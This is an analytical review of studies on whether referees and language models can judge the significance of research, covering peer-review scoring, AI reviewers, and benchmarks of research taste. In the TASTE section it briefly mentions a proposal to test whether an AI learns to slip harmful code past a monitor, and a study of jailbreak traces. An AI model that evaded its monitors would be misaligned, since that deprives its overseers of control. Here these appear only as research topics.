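One argument for leaving importance to readers is that referees judge it badly. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyse the reviews of 8,000 papers in *Nature Communications*. Comments about novelty and contribution were among the harshest and least constructive, and authors disputed them most often. Papers that received the harshest criticism of their novelty were cited more within three years than those that received the mildest. This doesn't prove that the referees were wrong, because the sample includes only accepted papers, and those that survived harsh criticism probably had other strengths that persuaded the editor.

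Selecting papers for interest can also make the literature less reliable. Suppose twenty teams test a drug that doesn't work, and each has a one in twenty chance of a positive result by luck. On average, one team will get one. If journals prefer interesting results, readers may see the one apparent success and none of the nineteen failures. The published record would then be misleading even if every team did sound work. PLOS ONE would consider all twenty papers, provided the later teams could justify repeating the test.

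The argument for filtering is that readers' time is scarce. Three referees who spend eight hours each on a paper use 24 hours, while 1,000 readers who spend ten minutes each deciding whether to read it use about 167, so even a fairly unreliable verdict from the referees could save time overall. But the journal can give readers that verdict without rejecting the paper. Rejection can waste time, because the authors send the paper elsewhere and new referees start again. eLife's *Scientific Publishing* lists avoiding this repeated review among the main aims of its system. A published rating of significance gives readers most of the benefit of a filter, and anyone who disagrees with the rating can still read the paper.

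Wang and colleagues would instead limit the influence of any referee's judgement until someone else has checked it. The person who writes a criticism wouldn't also turn it into a score. A second evaluator, who could be a language model, would check whether the criticism is supported by evidence, interprets the paper correctly and deserves the weight it carries. Authors could challenge the criticism, and if it later proved unfounded, the record would show that it had influenced the decision.

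This would work well for some criticisms of significance, such as that a result isn't new. The referee would have to name the earlier work, and the second evaluator could compare the two. But a referee who says a result is unimportant often has no comparable evidence to cite. If such judgements lose influence because nobody can support them, a journal could drift towards PLOS ONE's policy without choosing it. The second evaluator would also have to decide how much weight a criticism deserves, which is Kuhn's weighting problem again. Wang and colleagues accept that their proposal provides no rule for getting from the criteria to a decision. They have tried it on one borderline conference paper. All four people who checked an AI-written critique found this easier than ordinary reviewing. Such a small trial can show that the procedure is workable, but not that it leads to better decisions.

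## Language models as referees: correctness and importance scored apart

A journal that uses a language model to check criticisms or referee papers needs to know which questions the model answers well. The model's verdict on soundness might be useful even if its verdict on importance isn't. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) tested this in finance, where journals keep their referees' reports secret but anyone can see which papers they publish.

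### Four scores and eighteen publications

Lu and colleagues collected papers from the American Finance Association's 2024 annual meeting and six National Bureau of Economic Research meetings held that year. They excluded student posters and four papers with missing or possibly leaked information, which left 276. They used a three-sentence prompt to ask OpenAI's GPT-4o to review each paper as a referee for a finance journal. It scored each paper from 0 to 10 for originality, significance, correctness and exposition (clarity of writing), and gave a separate overall score out of 100.

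The researchers then checked which papers had appeared in one of the three leading finance journals within two years of the meeting. Only 18 (6.5%) had. A paper whose overall score was one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to be among them, an increase of 2.9 percentage points. The estimate controls for the authors' universities, publication records and editorial posts. GPT-4o's scores probably don't reflect memorized outcomes, because its training data ended before any of these papers came out. When Lu and colleagues gave it the titles and authors and asked whether the papers had been published, for 90% of them it answered that it didn't know.

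The table shows their results from testing each score separately. Each figure, calculated from those results, is the number by which the odds of publication in a leading journal are multiplied when the score rises by one standard deviation. A figure of 1 means no relationship, and a dagger marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Score | GPT-4o, finance | GPT-4o with a referee guide | GPT-4o, accounting | GPT-5, finance |
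|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1.64† | 1.23 | 4.75† | 2.24 |
| Correctness | 2.00† | 2.13† | 4.51† | 1.97† |
| Exposition | 1.95† | 1.01 | 3.56 | 1.63 |
| Originality | 0.93 | 0.83 | 2.47 | 0.86 |
| Significance | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.48 |

GPT-4o's scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. Its overall score was a worse predictor than either the correctness or the exposition score, presumably because it also reflects originality and significance. An editor who wanted to use these scores would do better to consider them separately than to rely on the overall score.

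For the second column, the researchers first gave GPT-4o a guide for referees by Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer, who advise that most submitted papers are correct and that the decision often depends on importance. With the guide, the significance scores were no more informative, and the overall score no longer predicted publication. The accounting column covers 41 papers from another conference, five of which were published in a leading accounting journal. For the last column, the researchers repeated the finance test with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

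Lu and colleagues conclude that "LLMs can check whether research is right, but not whether it matters." They recommend that journals use a model for the technical check and have people judge the contribution.

### What the null results can show

With only 18 publications, the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of GPT-4o's significance score runs from 0.53 to 1.42, so the data don't rule out a score that raises the odds of publication by a third, which would be useful to an editor. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the score roughly doubles the odds. The interval for correctness runs from 1.01 to 3.93, which is barely statistically significant.

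One score can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the gap between the estimates for correctness and scientific significance is borderline for GPT-4o and well within chance for GPT-5. GPT-5's estimate for scientific significance is positive and not far below its estimate for exposition, which Lu and colleagues count as supporting their conclusion. Repeating the test with GPT-5 therefore gives weak evidence that the newer model has the same limitation.

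Selection by the conferences makes importance harder to detect, because their committees had probably already rejected most papers on unimportant questions, leaving papers that differed less in importance than ordinary submissions do. NIH's percentile scores were similarly less informative among grants with good scores than across the whole range. But committees presumably reject unsound papers too, so selection could explain the result only if it narrowed the range of importance more than the range of soundness. GPT-4o's significance scores varied as much as its correctness scores did, and nobody has measured how much selection narrowed either range.

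The editors' decisions are a proxy for importance. Lu and colleagues cite research showing that referees have rejected papers that later became classics. They also cite an experiment in which 65% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance manuscript when they saw only an unknown author's name, compared with 23% when they saw only a Nobel laureate's. A model that judged importance better than editors could produce the same null result as one that couldn't judge it at all.

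The two-year limit may also favour clear and careful papers. When it expired, 249 of the 276 papers had not appeared in any journal, and some will eventually reach a leading one. A polished paper may need fewer rounds of revision and so appear sooner than an ambitious one. If so, correctness and exposition partly predict how quickly a paper is published. A different outcome, such as later citations, might give a different pattern.

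The claim that models can check whether research is right also goes beyond the evidence, because nobody checked the papers for errors. The study shows only that editors were more likely to publish papers that GPT-4o rated correct. It also has no human comparison, because the referees' scores are secret. Perhaps their scores for significance wouldn't have predicted publication either.

The study is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o, given a short prompt, is not a strong predictor of which of these already selected papers editors will publish soon. Telling it that importance matters didn't help. But the study can't show that language models are unable to judge importance, and it provides very little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and Lu and colleagues ran it at its lowest reasoning setting, so it did almost no reasoning before answering. They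 argue that greater knowledge doesn't supply the missing judgement, but comparing two older models on 18 publications can't establish this.

### What scientists think of AI criticisms

Another way to test AI referees is to have specialists rate each of their criticisms. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the journals' referees and the rest from three AI models, which could also read supplementary files, inspect the papers' code and search the web.

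The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. For correct criticisms with at least some significance, they then judged whether the evidence supported them. They also chose the best and worst human referee for each paper. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

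| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human referee, but their correct criticisms were more significant. Significance here means how much a criticism matters to the paper, not how much the paper matters to its field, so this result is not directly comparable with Lu and colleagues' result, which it appears to reverse. For example, pointing out that a study has no control group is a significant criticism even if the study matters little to its field.

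The rules probably helped the models too, because they limited each model to five criticisms, while the human referees averaged nearly nine and one made 72. A referee who lists every typo will have a lower average score than one who has to choose the five most serious problems.

The scientists often disagreed about significance. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct and 60% of the time on its significance. But correctness had only two possible answers, significance had three, and most criticisms were correct, so agreement on correctness was more likely by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common way to correct for this, gives 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Kim and colleagues prefer a measure designed for such lopsided data, which gives 0.82 and 0.44. Whether significance is more subjective than correctness therefore depends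 on how one corrects for chance.

The most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they lacked knowledge of what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper didn't give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. This was true, but the model gave it too much weight. The specialist explained that CERN keeps such material internally and that nobody expects authors to publish it. Other mistakes were factual, such as claims that something was missing when the paper contained it. The scientists did praise the models for checking statistics and reading code, which human referees often don't have time to do.

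A much larger trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where organisers added AI-written reviews to the human ones for all 22,977 main-track submissions. According to Lu and colleagues, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones at identifying technical errors. These ratings are opinions, not a count of real errors found. They don't necessarily conflict with the scientists' lower ratings for correctness, because a reviewer can find more real errors and also raise more false alarms. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so the pilot can't show whether AI verdicts on a paper's importance would have matched the committee's.

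Newer models have also been tested against the scientists' ratings. Kim and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with a scientist about a criticism's significance 57% of the time, almost as often as a second scientist did. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the same kind of task in *PremiseCheck*. In pairs of one criticism that the scientists rated significant and one that they didn't, GPT-5.5 scored the significant one higher 79% of the time when human referees had written both. When AI had written both, it did so 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

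One explanation is that human referees mix serious problems with trivial ones, while the AI reviewers had already left out most of the trivial ones to stay within their limit. The same model would then look competent or useless depending on how heavily the problems had been filtered beforehand. Conclusions drawn from conference papers have the same problem. But GPT-5.5 may also overrate whatever other models consider important, which would be a weakness in its judgement.

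### Splitting a criticism into premises

Breaking some criticisms into parts helps models judge them. Suppose a referee writes that *Pooled Testing for Private Wells* doesn't show a saving, because it never compares its method with testing every well. This criticism depends on two premises, that the paper makes no such comparison and that it would need one to show a saving. The second premise is true, but the first is false, since the manuscript compares its method's 92 tests with the 1,024 needed to test every well. An overseer can therefore reject the criticism without expertise in water testing.

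*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) automated this process. A language model wrote out the stated and unstated premises of each criticism, and logic software checked that they implied its conclusion. Fifteen graduate students in AI then rated the premises and the whole criticisms for 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Language models rated the same items and agreed with the students more closely about premises than about whole criticisms. For GPT-5, agreement corrected for chance was 0.37 on premises and 0.18 on whole criticisms. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 0.39 and 0.12. The other two models in this comparison also agreed with the students more closely about premises.

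Ryu and colleagues used a weakest-link rule like Ought's to combine the verdicts on the premises. This also improved agreement, but they compared the models' combined verdicts with the students' combined verdicts, not with the students' original opinions of the whole. The parts were easier to agree on, which supports the view that they can be answered, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the combined verdict is right.

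Splitting a criticism into checkable questions can't help if the criticism offers no reasons. Agreement on these bare claims ranged from 0.02 to 0.18 across eight models, lower than for any other type of comment. Claims that expressed a value judgement or lacked a supporting reason caused 36% of the disagreements. A typical example is "The contribution is too small", which has no premises to check until the referee explains what would have been large enough.

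Song and colleagues found a similar limit with a cheaper system. In their system, GPT-5.5 rewrites each comment as premises without seeing the paper, a smaller model checks each premise against the paper, and the comment gets the score of its weakest premise. They tested it on the comments that Kim and colleagues' scientists had rated. Given one comment with a factual error and one without, the system gave the faulty comment the lower score 67.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 67.8% of the time when it judged whole comments, at about twice the cost. When errors of judgement also counted, the system's rate fell to 53.5% and GPT-5.5's to 57.8%.

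Scoring an argument by its weakest premise suits factual errors, because one false premise can invalidate the argument. But an unreasonable criticism may have only true premises, as in the particle-physics example. When Song and colleagues averaged the premise scores in machine-learning reviews instead of taking the lowest, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.4% for factual errors, but rose from 53.3% to 54.7% when errors of judgement were also counted. These differences are small, and neither rule worked well for judgement.

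### Where researchers draw the line

Song and colleagues treat a comment as factually wrong if it misunderstands the paper, overlooks something in it, attributes something to it without basis or summarises it inaccurately. They class mistakes about importance, scope, novelty or what a field accepts as errors of judgement, along with unreasonable demands. Two of the researchers sorted 178 comments that the scientists had rejected as incorrect. One classed 80 as errors of judgement and the other 91, so a perfect fact-checker would miss about half of these mistakes.

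*ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) divides comments differently. *Assessment* covers whether a paper's claims have support and whether it meets scholarly standards. *Calibration* covers how valuable the contribution is and whether it suits the conference. The table applies both sets of definitions to invented comments on the wells paper.

| Comment | If it is wrong, *PremiseCheck* calls the error | *ReviewMap* calls the comment |
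|---|---|---|
| The paper never compares pooling with testing every well. | Factual | Assessment |
| Blood laboratories already use this method. | Judgement | Assessment |
| The authors should publish every laboratory log. | Judgement | Assessment |
| The saving is too small to interest a county. | Judgement | Calibration |

The two middle comments are harder to classify. Whether blood laboratories already use the method is a factual question, but a reader can't answer it from the paper. Whether authors should publish their logs depends on the customs of the field. *PremiseCheck* separates what a reader can check against the paper from everything else, while *ReviewMap* separates soundness from value. Judging either soundness or value may require a specialist. *ReviewMap* also makes a useful distinction within novelty, treating "someone has done this before" as an assessment and "this isn't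 new enough for us" as a calibration.

Na and Kim had three language models sort 17,654 comments on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026. They classed 80.5% as assessment and 17.4% as calibration, and couldn't place the rest. They found no explicit judgement of value in 17% of the reviews. Such judgements made up 34.5% of comments on strengths but 12.2% of comments on weaknesses. Referees may well have considered importance when they chose their scores, but they often left the reasons out of their reviews.

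The models agreed well on each comment's type (0.76 on average, corrected for chance). To check this method, five people sorted 470 other comments. The majority found 51 judgements of value where the models found 75, so the true share may be lower than 17.4%. The models agreed much less (0.33) on whether a referee had given evidence for a judgement of value. An editor could use the models to find the sentences in which referees judge a paper's importance, but would still need to decide whether the referees had supported those judgements.

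## Judging research proposals: the TASTE benchmark

Referees judge finished papers, but people who fund or assign research have to choose between plans before there are any results. That choice depends on research taste, so an overseer who wants to delegate it to a language model needs a way to measure the model's taste. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test whether models choose the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Their data also show how often researchers disagree with one another, and why.

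### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, in which small teams work on AI safety for four months. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted each proposal. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each of the 45 questions in the final set, and several rounds of filtering left three for each question. One of the resulting 135 proposals would test whether an AI gets better at slipping harmful code past a monitoring system after reading records of its earlier encounters with that system.

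Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals, with four of them reading each set of three proposals. They scored the high-level idea, the approach and the whole proposal separately. An overall score of 1 meant the proposal was typical of a language model, and 5 meant it was as good as a full-time researcher's idea. The instructions suggested averaging the idea and approach scores to get the overall score, but giving more weight to whichever part matters more in that area of research, which leaves Kuhn's weighting problem to each researcher. The researchers also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

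### How filtering raised agreement

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by taking two proposals for the same question to which one researcher had given different scores, and checking which proposal the researchers in the other discussion pair preferred.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
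| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

The initial figure of 53% is barely better than guessing. This may be partly because the proposals were so similar in quality. They all came from the same model, the filters had already removed the weaker ones, and 72% of the overall scores were a 2 or a 3. NIH panels have the same difficulty when they rank proposals that are all good. The result therefore doesn't show that researchers would disagree as much about a more varied set.

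Agreement over all judgements fell slightly after discussion. It rose only for judgements in which researchers had strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. That increase is about the size of its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The gap after discussion between agreement on confident judgements and on the rest is less likely to be due to chance.

For the benchmark, the researchers kept a pair of proposals only if one person had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also allowed pairs from different questions. Requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 64% to 79% for pairs from different questions and from 68% to 83% for pairs from the same question, though only 18 same-question comparisons were left. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40. This left 92 pairs, with 77%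 agreement.

These filters use only the first person's confidence and scores, so they don't select pairs because others agreed on them. If someone confidently gives one proposal a 4 and another a 2, the proposals probably differ in ways that other researchers can see too. The 77% is a reasonable estimate of agreement on clear cases.

But most cases weren't clear. Four people compared three proposals for each of 45 questions, which gave 540 judgements between proposals for the same question. A mentor faces this kind of choice when picking one of several ideas for a project. Only 19 of the 540 passed the filters for confidence and score gap. When pairs from different questions are included, 166 of roughly 14,000 possible comparisons passed.

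The benchmark also depends heavily on a few people's taste. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, and three supplied it for 79. Without the four proposals that appear most often, 52 pairs remain and agreement falls to about 70%.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model summarise 129 disagreements, draw up a list of causes and assign each disagreement to its main cause. The table groups the causes by what could settle the disagreements.

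| What could settle it | Cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checking (37%) | One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| | One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| | Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| | It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| A later experiment (23%) | They had different empirical expectations | 23% |
| A choice of values (21%) | They gave different weight to importance, tractability (how feasible the project is) and novelty | 21% |
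| Unclear (19%) | Other reasons | 19% |

More than a third of the disagreements were about things an overseer could settle without research taste, by rereading the proposal, searching the literature or asking the author what a sentence means. In the best case, where settling all of these made the researchers agree, agreement would rise from 53% to about 70%. The discussions gave researchers a chance to correct each other's misreadings, but overall agreement with the other pair didn't rise. Partners may also have adopted each other's opinions, which would bring them no closer to anyone else.

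Differences in empirical expectations were typically about how well a technique would work in new settings. An experiment could settle these, often the one being proposed. But some were about how future AI systems will behave, which nobody can test yet, so the 23% is an upper limit on the share that experiments could settle soon.

A discussion between two researchers shows why disagreements about values are harder to settle. The first preferred a simple initial study of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces. The second thought this lacked novelty and preferred a different idea. After they explained their reasons, the first researcher decided that the two ideas deserved equal scores. Each still ranked their own favourite higher, because they understood each other but cared about different things.

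The share of disagreements that come down to values could be smaller than 21%, because that category also includes disagreements about how important a particular proposal is, which can be factual. For example, two people who care equally about preventing attacks may rate a defence differently because they disagree about how common the attack will be. The share could also be larger, because some of the "other" disagreements may be about values. The percentages are rough, since a model sorted the disagreements and gave each only one main cause.

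The paper reports agreement between researchers only for the overall scores, so we can't tell whether they agreed more about the parts of a proposal than about the whole, or whether splitting the judgement made it easier. AI safety researchers can request the full data and could use it to calculate agreement for the high-level and approach scores.

### What the models got wrong

In the main test, Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the researchers' rubric and asked them to predict which proposal a researcher had preferred. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 60%. With 92 pairs, a model needs about 60% to be clearly better than guessing, and only Claude Fable 5 reached that level. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

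The rubric helped most models. Opus 4.8 scored 55% with it and 40% without it, and Fable 5 scored 46% without it. Adding examples of the researchers' past scores and comments had mixed effects. Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' written explanations suggest that they often used the examples to find crude patterns, such as one researcher's tendency to mark down projects that relied on synthetic data. Such patterns may help predict that researcher's scores, but they aren't a good way to judge a proposal.

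Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. The rubric included an instruction to ignore this, because all the proposals answered well enough. When both proposals were for the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on this factor, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three pairs. With the question visible, Fable 5 was right on 31% of same-question pairs and 69% of different-question pairs. Researchers agreed on 76% of the different-question pairs, so the model came fairly close to them there.

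Another test in the paper suggests that models may judge individual criteria better than they combine them into an overall choice. Five models compared the proposals separately on importance, tractability and novelty. Their overall choices closely followed their importance scores (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but those scores hardly predicted the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty scores had little connection with their overall choices but were more strongly correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51).

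If the novelty scores follow a bell curve, picking the more novel proposal would match the researchers roughly 65% to 72% of the time, more often than any of the five models' overall verdicts. Dawes's view that experts score the parts well but combine them badly may therefore apply to models too. But this pattern comes from the same 92 pairs and may reflect a few researchers' preference for novelty, so it needs to be tested on new proposals with new judges.

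### What happens when someone tries the ideas

If researchers disagree about whether a method will work, someone can try it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this for 43 ideas about how to prompt language models. Experts had written 19 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the other 24, and reviewers had already scored them all. They randomly assigned the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers then scored the results without knowing who or what had produced the idea. All scores in the table are out of ten.

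| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

Reviewers preferred the AI ideas at first, but those ideas lost between one and two points on every measure once someone had tried them. The human ideas lost much less and ended up slightly ahead, but that difference could be due to chance.

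For an overseer, it matters more whether the early scores predicted which ideas did well later, and they hardly did. The correlation between early and later overall scores was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For excitement, the measure closest to significance, it was −0.32 and 0.21. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few ideas; the 95% confidence interval for the −0.09 runs from about −0.48 to 0.33. Disagreement among reviewers would also hide part of any real relationship. The reviewers may have had some foresight, but there is no sign that they had much.

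The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. When they had only the idea, they often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Once they had the results, almost all discussed performance, and they noticed problems such as missing comparisons and high computing requirements. Changes to the plans explain little of the drop. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation, but excluding those ideas didn't alter the conclusions.

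But the later scores are still opinions. The novelty score of the AI ideas fell by a whole point, although trying an idea doesn't make it less new. Perhaps the full papers made similarities to earlier work easier to see, or perhaps disappointing results lowered every score. Although Si and colleagues chose ideas that someone could test within three months, testing them took about 4,400 hours, compared with about 160 hours for reviewing the results. Few overseers would have the resources to settle every disagreement this way.

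### Comparing proposals with what researchers do next

A cheaper approach is to compare a model's ideas with the research people later do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature from four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with 11,566 papers from those areas published in 2026. Another model judged whether a proposal and a paper had the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. As a human baseline, the team measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another.

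The proposals reached about 26% of the human level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. They matched problems and motivations far more often than approaches, partly because approaches are more specific. Among human papers on machine learning systems, 28% shared a problem with another paper and 4% shared an approach. In the same area, the best set of proposals from Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched 12% of the papers' problems and 1.3% of their approaches.

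In one example, models made of many smaller "expert" networks run slowly when the experts they need aren't already in memory. Researchers retrained the part that chooses the experts so that it would reuse recent ones. An AI instead proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which experts it would need. This counts as a mismatch on approach, but the AI's idea isn't obviously worse.

Matching human work is a doubtful measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but when eleven reviewers scored a sample of proposals and papers, it received the lowest overall rating of the six models, 22.5 out of 100. The two models trained before 2026 also matched more ideas than the four newer ones, even though the newer models' training data may have included 2026 papers.

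Zhong and colleagues argue that proposals without a human counterpart are weaker, not overlooked opportunities. Reviewers gave these proposals a lower average score for expected success, 47 compared with 54 for proposals that matched a paper, but the overall ratings were almost the same, at 38 and 39. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-written, which may have affected their scores. If early reviews predict results as poorly as they did in Si and colleagues' study, a lower score for expected success is weak evidence that an idea would fail.

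Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested a narrower decision. They showed eight models the goal and main results of a machine-learning project and asked which of two directions the project should pursue next. The project's authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. The test used 80 pairs from 19 papers. Each pair was shown in both orders because the order of the options can affect a model's choice.

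Models saw each pair in both orders. They chose the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs and the alternative both times in 15% to 36%. In the rest, their choice changed with the order. Random guessing would give the authors' direction both times in 25% of pairs. In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would give 50%.

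A high score on this test doesn't require much taste. In 80% of the pairs, the authors' suggestion was closer to the project description by a computer measure of text similarity, so a rule that always picked the closer option would have beaten every model. Disagreeing with the authors can also be sensible. In one project, an AI assistant chose the right tool 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out that only about 35% of ten-step tasks would then succeed (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) and recommended making long tasks more reliable. The authors preferred to improve the software that coordinates the system. Trehan and Chopra call their measure alignment with authors, not accuracy, because the alternative might be the better direction.

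### Researchers with different tastes

If good researchers have different tastes, no single model can match all of their choices. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of proposals. Two of them judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices in five. Any fixed ranking must differ from one researcher's choice in each of those five pairs, so it can match at most 15 of their 20 choices, or 75%.

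The team had a language model score every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty, importance and depth. The reference rubric made importance close to a factual question. A proposal gets a 0 if there is little evidence beyond the author's word that the problem matters, and can get a 3 if an authoritative survey names it as a central open problem. A trained outsider could check this in a library, but the rule would undervalue an important problem that nobody else has noticed yet.

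A formula then combined the scores to predict each researcher's choices. With the same weights for everyone, it scored 0.680 on a measure of accuracy that counts confident choices more heavily. Adjusting the weights for each person made almost no difference (0.679). Adding personal rules for particular kinds of proposal raised the score to 0.693, equivalent to about one more correct prediction among the 70 test choices. For the two researchers who disagreed so often, the full method raised the number of correct predictions from four to eight for one and lowered it from seven to six for the other. Fan and colleagues had only 15 earlier choices from each person, which is very little data for learning six weights and a set of rules. They showed that researchers' tastes differ, but have not yet shown that a formula can capture the differences reliably.

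### Is agreement with experts the right target?

Agreement with experts is a sensible target for a tool meant to save experts' time. A model that predicted their preferences well could screen hundreds of ideas and show experts the most promising ones. Expert opinion is also often the best guide available for choosing a project.

But the right target for a model depends on why the researchers in TASTE disagree. If a researcher misread a proposal, the model should follow the text, not the researcher's reading. If two researchers expect different results, the right answer is whatever the experiment would show. If they disagree about how much novelty should count, the model needs to be given the priorities of whoever is funding the research.

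A model could disagree with a preference label because it misunderstood the proposal, made a better prediction or had different priorities. The label may also be a minority view. On 16 of the 92 proposal pairs in TASTE, the scores of researchers outside the discussion pair mostly favoured the other proposal. So the gap between 60% and 77% shows that models don't yet predict these researchers' preferences well, but it doesn't measure how much worse the models' research judgement is.

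A better benchmark would record the reason for each preference and test some of the predictions. Each TASTE project is meant to occupy two people for four months, so carrying out just 20 of them would take more than 13 years of one person's work. Si and colleagues suggest that AI agents could eventually do such experiments, which would greatly reduce the human labor required. But an experiment can only show whether an idea works, and it takes longer to find out whether the idea matters to other researchers.

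## Citations and forecasts of later impact as stand-ins for significance

An overseer could judge whether a result matters by how often other researchers go on to cite it. This is the usual measure, since researchers tend to cite work they have used or have to answer. But citations take years to build up, and editors and funders have to decide sooner. Several groups have therefore trained language models to predict which papers researchers will cite most.

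### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's impact as the total number of citations it can expect to receive. If *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations that paper *p* gets in year *t* after publication, and E stands for the expected value, its impact is

*I*(*p*) = E[*c*₁(*p*)] + E[*c*₂(*p*)] + E[*c*₃(*p*)] + …

with no last year. The sum can be infinite if people never stop citing a paper, but one can still compare two such papers by the gap between their running totals. If one gets three citations a year for ever and the other gets two, the first one's lead keeps growing, so it has more impact. Taste, in this scheme, is the ability to recognise and propose ideas with high impact.

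Future citations can't be counted yet, so the team used the counts to date. It formed 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics, from 2.1 million arXiv papers dated up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same subcategory and appeared at about the same time, but one had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. The team then trained language models to read both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, write out their reasoning, and pick the paper with more citations, with a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one.

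The table gives results for the larger of the team's two main models, which has 30 billion parameters. The team tested the model on every pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%.

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
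| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Referees' scores at the conference ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online and in the news | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training. The trained judge scored about one point higher, a difference that could be due to chance, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, with 87.5% to the judge's 83.5%. A strong general model seems to already have most of the ability that the training gave the smaller one.

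Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge had only learned which topics are popular, or which abstracts sound like the work of well-known groups. They used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and appeared in the same quarter, and 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points for both main models, so the judge had learned something beyond reputation and broad topic, though perhaps nothing deeper than which of two similar papers has the more general title.

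### Easy pairs and short waits

For the main test, Tong and colleagues kept only pairs in which one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. This rule excluded pairs such as a paper with 60 citations and one with 40, although an editor often has to choose between two decent papers that close. The ICLR pairs were even easier, because the team removed the papers that referees disagreed about most, then paired papers from the top tenth of referees' ratings with papers from the bottom tenth. This may be why a judge trained on citations scored higher on referees' ratings than on citations.

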